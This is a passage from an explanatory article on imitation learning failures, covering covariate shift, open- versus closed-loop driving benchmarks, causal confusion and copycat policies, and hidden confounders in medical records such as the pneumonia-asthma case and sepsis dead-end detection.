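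If the training data contain the right states in the wrong proportions, an engineer can correct for this by reweighting, which multiplies each recorded state's contribution to the loss by its density ratio. Each frame at the edge of the lane, where the ratio was 20, would count 20 times. Spencer and colleagues prove that reweighting can reduce the extra cost to order Tε if the ratio is finite and the engineer can estimate it well.

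Reweighting can't help if the driver never went near the edge, because there are no frames from there to reweight. It also works less well when there are only a few. With a ratio of 2,000, ten frames count as much as 20,000 ordinary ones, so the policy's behaviour at the edge depends on whatever happened in those ten.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DrilDICE, a method for data that record the expert's states in skewed proportions. Since the right proportions are unknown, DrilDICE trains the policy to do well under unfavourable ones. It considers only proportions that some policy could produce and penalises those far from the proportions in the data.

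In one test, researchers resampled data from a small four-room grid world so that one room's share rose from 8.9% to 40%, leaving the other rooms under-represented. On a scale where the expert scores 100, ordinary cloning averaged 55 over its worst quarter of runs, while DrilDICE averaged 80. With similarly rebalanced data for a simulated two-legged walker, the average score was 23 for cloning and 74 for DrilDICE.

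The gains were more uneven when most of the records came from late in each run. The walker's score still rose from 8 to 48, but the score of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, rose only from 2.4 to 5.7. One likely reason is that the data contained few examples of how to get started. DrilDICE assigns weights only to recorded states, so it can reduce the influence of overrepresented states but can't supply ones missing from the data.

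### Driving tests with and without feedback

Tests of driving policies show how far the two error rates can diverge. An open-loop test compares a policy's planned path with the one a human driver took. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive in a simulator. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests score a policy in the expert's states, while closed-loop tests score it in the states its own driving leads to.

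*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) ran both tests on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. It used 1,118 scenarios, each lasting 15 seconds in simulation. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which other cars react.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
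|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

The two rankings are almost opposites. PDM-Open predicted the human's path best, although it received only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. In one scenario it planned along the human driver's lane, but after half a second of simulation it was extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road. IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed on the road throughout.

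Compounding error explains only part of the disagreement. IDM lost open-loop points in that scenario for a good choice of lane. The rule-based planners also had some advantages in the closed-loop test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to IDM's. That similarity explains little of IDM's lead, since IDM scored 76 even when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. PDM-Closed had another advantage, because it chooses among candidate plans with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own.

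*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a policy that learned entirely by practising in simulation, without human data, and beat the previous best results on nuPlan and two other benchmarks. Unlike the learned planners in the table, this policy had trained on the consequences of its own actions. The results in the table therefore don't show that rules drive better than learning.

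Newer open-loop tests are more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes. Distance from the human's path was a poor predictor of driving score. UniAD had the smallest error of seven planners but the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, though the scores they list give −0.14. With only seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

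NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Across eight planners, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving.

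They also cite work by Waymo, the driverless-car company, in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop loss as the company increased data and computing power for models of a single design. The relationship did not hold between designs. Cowling's robot-arm results fit that pattern, since the two policies with almost equal errors but very different success rates had different designs.

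## Causal confusion: copying a cue instead of a reason

In causal confusion, a policy relies on a cue instead of the expert's reason for acting. It can still match the expert on almost every recorded frame, because the cue is reliable while the expert is in control. Once the policy takes over, its own actions may determine the cue.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two driving policies are trained by behavioural cloning on the same camera recordings. The first policy's images include the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second policy's images have the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and because the light stays off until somebody brakes, it has no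 cue to start braking.

Suppose the driver brakes once every 500 frames, for 50 frames at a time, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on two frames in every 500, when the driver presses the pedal and when the driver releases it. The rule agrees with the driver on 99.6% of frames, but a car that follows it never brakes, because the light stays off until the pedal is pressed.

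A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows where the false association comes from:

$$\text{light}_t \leftarrow (\text{state}_{t-1},\ \text{action}_{t-1}) \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}_t \rightarrow \text{action}_t$$

Everything the camera shows now depends on the previous state and action. If the driver was already braking for a pedestrian, the camera shows the brake light on and the pedestrian still in the road. Only the pedestrian influences what the driver does next, but the light and the braking occur together because both depend on the previous state and action.

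Intervening, or setting a variable from outside to see what changes, would reveal the difference. In the numbers above, the driver is braking in 49 of the 50 frames with the light on, or 98%. If a mechanic rewired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake in only 10% of frames.

### Better prediction, worse control

To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input of standard test tasks. They used MountainCar (an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the unaltered Atari games and on versions of MountainCar and Hopper with random noise in place of the previous action.

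All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The policies without the extra information earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

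De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier driving experiment that showed the same pattern, from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019) by Dequan Wang and colleagues. Two policies with the same design learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both received an overhead view of the scene, and one also received the car's own recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
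|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but drove little more than half as far. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though this difference is less certain because the counts varied so much. Both policies trained on demonstrations with deliberate disturbances, a common remedy for covariate shift, but this did not remove the problem here.

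Simple driving data make such shortcuts easier to miss. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes, a popular data set, lead models to underuse perceptual information. This fits the results for PDM-Open, which predicted human paths well without any information about other vehicles.

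### Searching for the right cause

Statistical tests on demonstration data may not identify what caused the expert's actions. In the MountainCar demonstrations, the two real causes, position and velocity, shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, while the previous action, a false cause, shared 0.65. A standard test checks whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On this test, all three variables fell below 0.03 bits, and the previous action scored highest. The previous state and action determine the current position and velocity exactly, so the current values add almost no information.

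Instead, de Haan and colleagues train a single policy that can act on any candidate explanation, then use interventions to choose among the candidates. If the observation X consists of n variables, a candidate graph G is a list of n ones and zeros, with a one for each variable that influences the expert. The policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\ G])$$

where f is a neural network with weights φ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, which blanks out every variable marked zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish a blanked variable from one that happens to be zero. During training, G varies at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever variables remain. MountainCar has three variables, including the previous action, and therefore eight candidates. The right one keeps position and velocity and blanks the previous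 action.

The choice among candidates can then rest on trials or on the expert's answers:

- In a trial, the policy acts on one candidate for a whole episode, and the researchers record the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, and the next trial favours candidates with a high predicted reward.
- With an expert available, the researchers collect states by running a mixture of the candidate policies and select the states where the candidates disagree most. The expert says what to do in those states, and the candidate that agrees best wins.

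The regression is useful because the number of candidates doubles with every extra variable. For Pong, a separate network compressed each screen into 30 numbers. That gives more than a billion candidates, but the regression has to estimate only 30 weights.

After tens of trial episodes, the method had found the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper and performed nearly as well as the policy that never saw the previous action. GAIL, which learns by comparing its own practice runs with the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the method matched a policy trained on compressed screens without the cue, although compression had lowered the scores.

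Expert answers closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, but they took far fewer queries than DAgger, which asks the expert to label states that the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Expert answers didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

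The method also depends on having a separate number for each cause. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. Trials have a more serious drawback outside a simulator, because somebody has to let a car drive while relying on the brake light to learn that it is the wrong cue.

### Copying the last action

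Causal confusion also arises without anyone adding a misleading cue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe the copycat problem, in which the imitator repeats the expert's previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from past observations. For example, a driver at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only one frame of that recording, but a car controlled this way would stay stopped after the light turns green.

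They looked for copying in six simulated robots whose policies saw the joint positions in the last two frames but not the velocities. They tried to predict each action from the nine before it, and on all six robots the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The imitator's prediction error was eight times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on a humanoid robot. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move, much like Cowling's robot arm.

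Removing the earlier frame takes away information the policy needs to judge velocity, and policies with one frame scored worse than those with two on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues therefore kept both frames and used three networks. The first turns the frames into a set of features, the second uses them to choose an action, and the third is trained to recover the expert's previous action. Training rewards the first network for making the third fail.

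The third network also receives the expert's next action, so training does not reward the first network for removing information that the previous and next actions share. The policy still needs that information. The method also adds noise to the features and penalises surplus information in them.

With this method, the reward rose from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 for the walker, where the expert scored 2,428. The humanoid improved only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. In a version for Hopper without the added noise, the reward was more than twice that of plain cloning, even though the error on held-out expert actions was more than ten times as high.

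Wen and colleagues could run De Haan and colleagues' graph-based method on four robots, and it did worse than plain cloning on all of them. They believe it failed to separate the observations into distinct variables. Their own method brought no significant improvement with camera images.

A related failure in driving is the inertia problem, in which a car stops and doesn't set off again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) studied it in a driving simulator, CARLA, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their expert was a program designed to obey traffic rules and avoid every collision. The imitators saw a camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the imitators learned to treat low speed as a cue for not accelerating.

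Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of test drives that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data, and in most conditions, 10 hours gave the best overall results. They explain that ordinary driving dominated the data, and variety grew too slowly by comparison.

They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visible signs such as traffic lights and free road instead of relying on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to set off, and the researchers did not consider the problem solved.

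### Hiding the cue or marking the reason

Covering the dashboard works if an engineer already knows that the brake light is misleading. An engineer who doesn't know this can try dropout, which blanks inputs at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, dropout helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown but not on the other two games. When Wen and colleagues applied dropout to the earlier frame, five of their six robots did worse than with plain cloning.

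Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which observed features to mask by controlling how each demonstration starts. Suppose an engineer places a pedestrian at a random distance from the car and then lets the expert drive. The distance affects whether the expert brakes, but it is unrelated to whether the brake light was on at the start. The method masks a feature if it finds no starting condition that is statistically linked both to that feature and to the expert's later actions.

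Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a feature that the expert uses. Randomising the starting point also makes the method less likely to keep a misleading feature. It needs no reward and no further questions to the expert, but it needs observations split into separate features and new demonstrations from chosen starting points. An engineer therefore can't apply it to an old log, and in a chemical plant the most informative starting points may be too dangerous to set up.

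People can also show which parts of a scene matter to them by where they look. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record players' gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games, which took no effort from the players beyond looking at the screen. An additional training loss pushes the policy's image network to respond most strongly where the player looked, including just before and after each frame. The finished policy doesn't need the eye tracker.

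Across 15 games, using gaze improved the average score over plain cloning by 13%, and by 27% when the screen also displayed the previous action. OREO, which masks whole objects at random during training, improved the same two averages by 13% and 11%. In Q*bert, displaying the previous action cut plain cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze recovered only part of the loss, raising the score to 5,840. In CARLA, the gain from gaze was about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

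Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A player can ignore a number displayed on the screen by not looking at it, but an action that the policy infers from movement between frames has no location to look away from. The researchers also discarded any recording in which the player was distracted or performed poorly, so the gaze data was also filtered for success.

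With Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, the teacher marks the relevant objects directly. Their example is a robot that learns to pick up a cup while a bowl always stands beside it. Suppose the cup is at position c along a table and the bowl is always 10 cm further along, at b. Then every rule of the form

$$x = w\,c + (1-w)(b - 10)$$

sends the gripper to the cup, whatever the weight w. More demonstrations with the same arrangement can't determine w. If somebody moves the bowl another 20 cm away, a policy with w = 0.5 misses the cup by 10 cm.

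In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small markers on the objects that matter and names them aloud during the demonstration. The robot learns to extract the marked positions, and software blanks out everything in the image except the relevant objects. A second network then learns to produce the same features from the full image, so the robot can work without markers or spoken instructions.

Dai and colleagues tested this with ten people who had five minutes to teach a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had time for about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, and 11 without them. After training on seven minutes of pooled data from each condition, the robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might do less well. A marker also shows what the teacher was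 attending to, but not what they were trying to prevent.

### Current practice in driving

Developers still design training to avoid these shortcuts. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open recipe published in November for training a camera-based driving policy, addresses the copycat problem by withholding the car's speed from the policy at first. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy can predict future speed well by repeating the current speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

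The recipe first trains the network to recognise the road and other vehicles without access to the car's speed. A planner that receives the speed then learns to drive. In the last stage, the planner also receives three target points along the intended route. These can become another shortcut if the policy steers towards them regardless of the road, so training drops each point 91% of the time, leaving about 75% of the examples with none.

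KE:SAI also adds a camera frame from one second earlier. This kind of history made the policy worse in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, but without it the speed reading would be the planner's only information about motion. Using the same weights on six benchmarks, the policy performs about as well as the best published policies trained under the same conditions. Those overall scores don't isolate the effect of withholding the speed.

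### Confounding or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues, who proposed the three regimes of covariate shift, dispute the causal diagnosis. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together, so that observing one is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody set it. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, they argue, the policy observes everything relevant. For a complete state s and an action a,

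$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$$

where do(s) means setting the state from outside. On this view, there is no confounding to remove. With unlimited data from every state and a policy flexible enough to match the expert, cloning would learn the right rule even with the brake light in view. Spencer and colleagues instead blame limited data or a restricted model. The policy's few errors cluster around a feature that predicts the expert well but changes as soon as the imitator acts.

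The two sides are partly describing different quantities. Observing and setting differ for the light alone, as the figures of 98% and 10% show, but not for the light and road together. The log also contains evidence against the bad rule, because the light and the pedal disagree in two frames out of 500. A policy would have to look at the road to get those frames right as well, but learning to do so improves its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, a gain that can be easy to miss with a small data set or a weak model.

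If Spencer and colleagues are right, enough varied data will fix the problem even if the cue remains. Some of de Haan and colleagues' results support this. A few of their policies caught up after many more demonstrations, and GAIL learned about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action. DAgger also recovered given enough queries. Both GAIL and DAgger train on states that the imitator itself reaches, without searching for causes.

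Cloning did well on Spencer and colleagues' benchmarks, scoring −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 on MountainCar and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. These results are weaker evidence because de Haan and colleagues' policies did well on the same tasks without the previous action as input. The scores are relevant to the dispute only if Spencer and colleagues' cloned policies received that input.

The causal account predicts that hiding the right variable will help without any new demonstrations, and it did in the MountainCar and Hopper trials. Codevilla and colleagues' finding that inertia grew with more data does not clearly favour this account, because their extra hours added little variety, and Spencer and colleagues expect more data to solve the problem only when the data cover every state.

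Under both accounts, testing on held-out demonstrations should miss the problem, because the cue stays reliable while the expert drives. Spencer and colleagues also accept that if the expert acted on something the policy can't observe, the causal diagnosis is correct and even unlimited data won't help.

A careful expert is a problem for both accounts even when the policy can observe everything. Suppose a driver is always braking by the time a pedestrian is five metres away. The log then has no frame with a pedestrian that close and the brake light off, but an imitator that brakes late will encounter that situation. Policies that fit the log equally well may differ on whether to brake there, and more records of the same careful driving wouldn't resolve the difference, as with the plant operator's tank.

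## Reasons missing from the record: the case of medicine

A doctor may send a patient to intensive care because of a grey complexion, while the record contains only the temperature, the blood tests and the transfer. The complexion is a hidden reason, meaning information that the expert acted on but the record doesn't contain. This problem differs from causal confusion, in which the data contain the right cue but the policy relies on another one.

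### When a hidden reason does no harm

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when an imitator can match an expert who has more information. Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drone films each car's position and speed from above but not the tail lights, and drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead:

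$$\text{action} \leftarrow \text{tail light} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

The light influences what the driver does. It also affects how well the action turns out, because speeding up is dangerous when the car ahead is braking.

A version with only zeros and ones shows how much this can lower a clone's score. Let Z be the recorded traffic and L the unrecorded light. The right action is 1 when Z and L are equal and 0 when they differ, and L is 1 half the time whatever Z is. The driver sees both, always acts correctly and scores 1. For each value of Z, half the logged actions are ones and half are zeros. A perfect clone reproduces those proportions, but because it can't see the light, it is right half the time and scores 0.5. No other rule based on Z alone does better, even with unlimited data.

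To find out whether copying can work, an engineer draws a graph of the causes and erases the arrows that leave the action. The imitator's inputs must then block every remaining path between the action and the outcome. Roughly speaking, an input blocks a path by lying on it. If some set of inputs blocks them all, an imitator that chooses each action as often as the expert did for the same values of those inputs will match the expert's outcomes. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that if no such set exists, no method can guarantee a match from the graph alone.

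The motorway example fails the test because the open path runs through the tail light, which the drone didn't record. A driver's mood would probably pass. An impatient driver may accelerate harder, but if mood affects safety only through the pedal, an imitator that accelerates hard as often as the driver does gets the same results. When an example fails the test, the data can sometimes still help, for instance if the log contains an intermediate measurement through which the action has all of its effect on the outcome. A policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of that measurement may then reproduce the outcomes too.

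The grey complexion fails the test because it influences the doctor's decision and is also a sign of how ill the patient is, which affects survival whatever the doctor does.

### An expert that sees too much

One remedy is to stop the expert from using hidden information, which is possible when the expert is a program. Driving researchers often train a policy, called the student, on demonstrations by a program that reads the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator. The student has to rely on cameras and other sensors. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied this mismatch in information. If the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recordings used to train the student show a car braking for no visible reason. The program can also drive with very small safety margins because it has exact speeds. Copying those margins is dangerous for the student,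 which has to estimate speeds from its sensors.

Nguyen and colleagues limited the program to road users and traffic lights that the student's cameras could see. They also made it slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room when turning across oncoming traffic. Then they trained the same student design on equal amounts of driving by the old program and the new one.

On 36 simulated routes of about two kilometres, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The program's own score stayed at 73 after the changes, so the changes made it a better teacher but did not improve its driving. On much shorter routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

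The program also had a full route to follow, while the student received a single target point and sometimes steered straight at it regardless of traffic. Changing how the network used the target raised the score on the long routes to 40.7, and supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42.1. With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the best student scored 62. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors and other limits of cloning.

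They tuned these restrictions by hand for one simulator and left open whether the approach would work with human demonstrations. A hospital, for example, could hardly ask its doctors to ignore a patient's complexion.

### Why asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weight per feature. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

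The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

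The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use them on patients. They could have addressed the asthma pattern, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, though wheezing was also an input and might have partly taken its place. They worried more that nobody could inspect the networks for other patterns of this kind. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and its predictions could lead to these patients being sent home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and correct it.

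Whether the original prediction was wrong depends on its use. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, and 20% would die if they were at home. If every asthmatic patient in the log received intensive care, then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 5\%, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{home})) = 20\%$$

A life insurer estimating next year's claims needs the death rate for asthmatic patients under usual care, because hospitals will presumably go on treating them as before. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the death rate for patients who are sent home. If it relies on the rate under usual care and sends 1,000 asthmatic patients home, 200 of them die instead of 50, because they no longer get the care that kept the rate low.

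A policy cloned from the doctors' decisions would not have made this mistake, because it would have sent asthmatic patients to intensive care as the doctors did. Cloning can preserve a precaution even when the data don't include the reason for it. The pneumonia models instead learned to predict the outcomes that the precaution produced, and the hospital would have used those predictions to decide who could go without it.

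Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the project's data sets with a readable model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. On 14,199 patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, versus 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw any curve, but someone must first recognise that it is misleading, which requires knowledge from outside the data.

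### Jumps at treatment thresholds

The age curve in the pneumonia model had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care early. The second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but it is less certain and could be an artefact of the model.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues, 2025) examines how treatment cut-offs distort recorded risk. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose test result is 2.0 or higher, and the treatment halves the risk of death. Without treatment, the risk would be 10% at a result of 1.9 and 11% at 2.0. The recorded risks are 10% and 5.5%, so a model that predicts them accurately ranks the sicker patient as the safer one.

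Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In some hospital data, patients with moderately raised creatinine died more often than those with severely raised levels, apparently because doctors treated the severe cases more aggressively.

A sharp cut-off can also help an analyst estimate a treatment's effect. Patients at 1.9 and 2.0 are nearly alike except for their treatment, so the analyst can compare their death rates. This works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and doctors don't move borderline patients across it. When doctors instead judge each case carefully, the record usually doesn't show what happens to nearly identical patients without the treatment.

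### Records that contain deaths

Medical records contain many failures, unlike the log of a driver who never crashes. In the pneumonia data, 1,542 patients died, or nearly 11%. The main distortion comes from doctors choosing treatments according to risk, so that the patients who receive a treatment differ from those who don't. For example, suppose a drug helps everyone, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

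| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 1 of 100 | 18 of 900 |
| Severely ill | 270 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| All | 271 of 1,000 | 58 of 1,000 |

The drug lowers the death rate from 2% to 1% among the mildly ill and from 40% to 30% among the severely ill. But overall, 27% of patients who received it died, compared with 6% of those who didn't. An analyst can compare equally ill patients if the record includes severity, but if doctors judged severity at the bedside and didn't write it down, the drug appears to raise the death rate.

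A success filter makes this worse. Doctors gave the drug to half of these patients, but only 44% of the survivors had received it. A policy cloned from the survivors' records, without severity data, would therefore give a helpful drug less often than the doctors did.

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, criticise earlier methods that treated every action in a survivor's record as beneficial and every action before a death as harmful. Patients can survive a poor decision or die despite good ones. They instead look for individual decisions that had an immediate bad effect when a better option was evident. They estimate that sepsis mortality would be 19.6% lower with their method than with the best competing one, but the estimate comes from past records.

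### Finding medical dead ends

Recorded deaths also let researchers look directly for states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) call these states dead ends in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, and their method looks for them and for treatments likely to lead to them. It does not try to find the best treatment, which would require knowing how all the alternatives turn out. Evidence that one treatment usually ends badly can be enough to advise against it.

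The method assigns a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. For a patient in state s who receives treatment a, the value of that treatment is

$$Q_D(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is the value of s′ if the patient gets the best available treatment from then on. If the patient dies or recovers in that step, the second term is zero. Training carries the −1 for a death back through the records to earlier states from which death was hard to avoid.

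The value has a direct meaning, since −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. If Q_D is −0.8, the patient has an 80% chance of dying even with the best care afterwards. In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy avoids dangerous treatments in proportion to their risk if it obeys

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing treatment a in state s. It would then choose the treatment with a value of −0.8 at most 20% of the time. A second network learns from recoveries, with a reward of +1 for each, and serves as a check on the first.

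They applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The treatments were 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. On patients held out from training, the method flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Among patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

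A red flag is a warning, not proof that death is inevitable. The threshold for the first network was −0.25, far from the −1 that defines a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues chose this threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms. They applied it to the median value across treatments because estimates for rarely used treatments can be extreme.

They also compared 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, aligning their records at the first flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. Afterwards, the survivors improved while the other patients got worse. The treatments doctors chose also had lower estimated values than the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the two groups were not inherently different and that the choice of treatment may have mattered.

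Patients with similar measurements may still have differed in ways that doctors could see at the bedside. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who already looked close to death, those doses would appear to lead to dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues leave the causal relationship between treatments and outcomes to further work. They did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review its warnings.

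### Reasons lost in preparing the data

Sometimes the record contains the doctor's reason, but the analyst accidentally removes it when preparing the data. Medical measurements arrive at irregular times, so researchers often average them over fixed intervals before training. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise reward from a fixed data set without acting in the world. It found that 43 of them had used data resampled to regular times.

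Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 14:10 and increases the insulin at 14:24. If the record is divided into four-hour bins, both events fall between 12:00 and 16:00. The recommended practice is to pair each bin's treatment with measurements from the previous bin, so that a measurement taken after a decision isn't mistaken for its cause. The increase in insulin then appears to follow the morning's normal glucose levels and to cause the high reading at 14:10, as if insulin raised glucose.

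Frost and colleagues looked for this problem in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving insulin. They found more than 41,000 pairs in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, or a low reading preceded a reduction. In over 70% of the pairs, both events fell into the same bin, which reversed their apparent order. This share rose with the width of the bin. The nurse or doctor responded to high readings after a median of 14 minutes. If bins start at arbitrary moments, two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same one-hour bin about 77% of the time and the same four-hour bin about 94% of the time.

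Averaging also merged separate decisions into one and hid episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, because a patient with one very low and one high reading can have a normal average.

To test the effect on policies, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests before human trials. The demonstrations came from a competent but imperfect policy that made decisions at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They then trained three algorithms, including behavioural cloning, on the original data and on resampled versions.

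Every policy trained on four-hour bins performed worse than the policy that supplied the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. The cloned policies trained on binned data did especially badly, with nearly all of their simulated episodes ending early because glucose reached an extreme level.

Retrospective evaluation, the usual way of checking such policies, did not reveal the problem. It uses old records to estimate how a new policy would perform, without trying it on anyone. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original data, but on binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. The evaluation and the policy were both based on the same reversed events, so they had similar errors.

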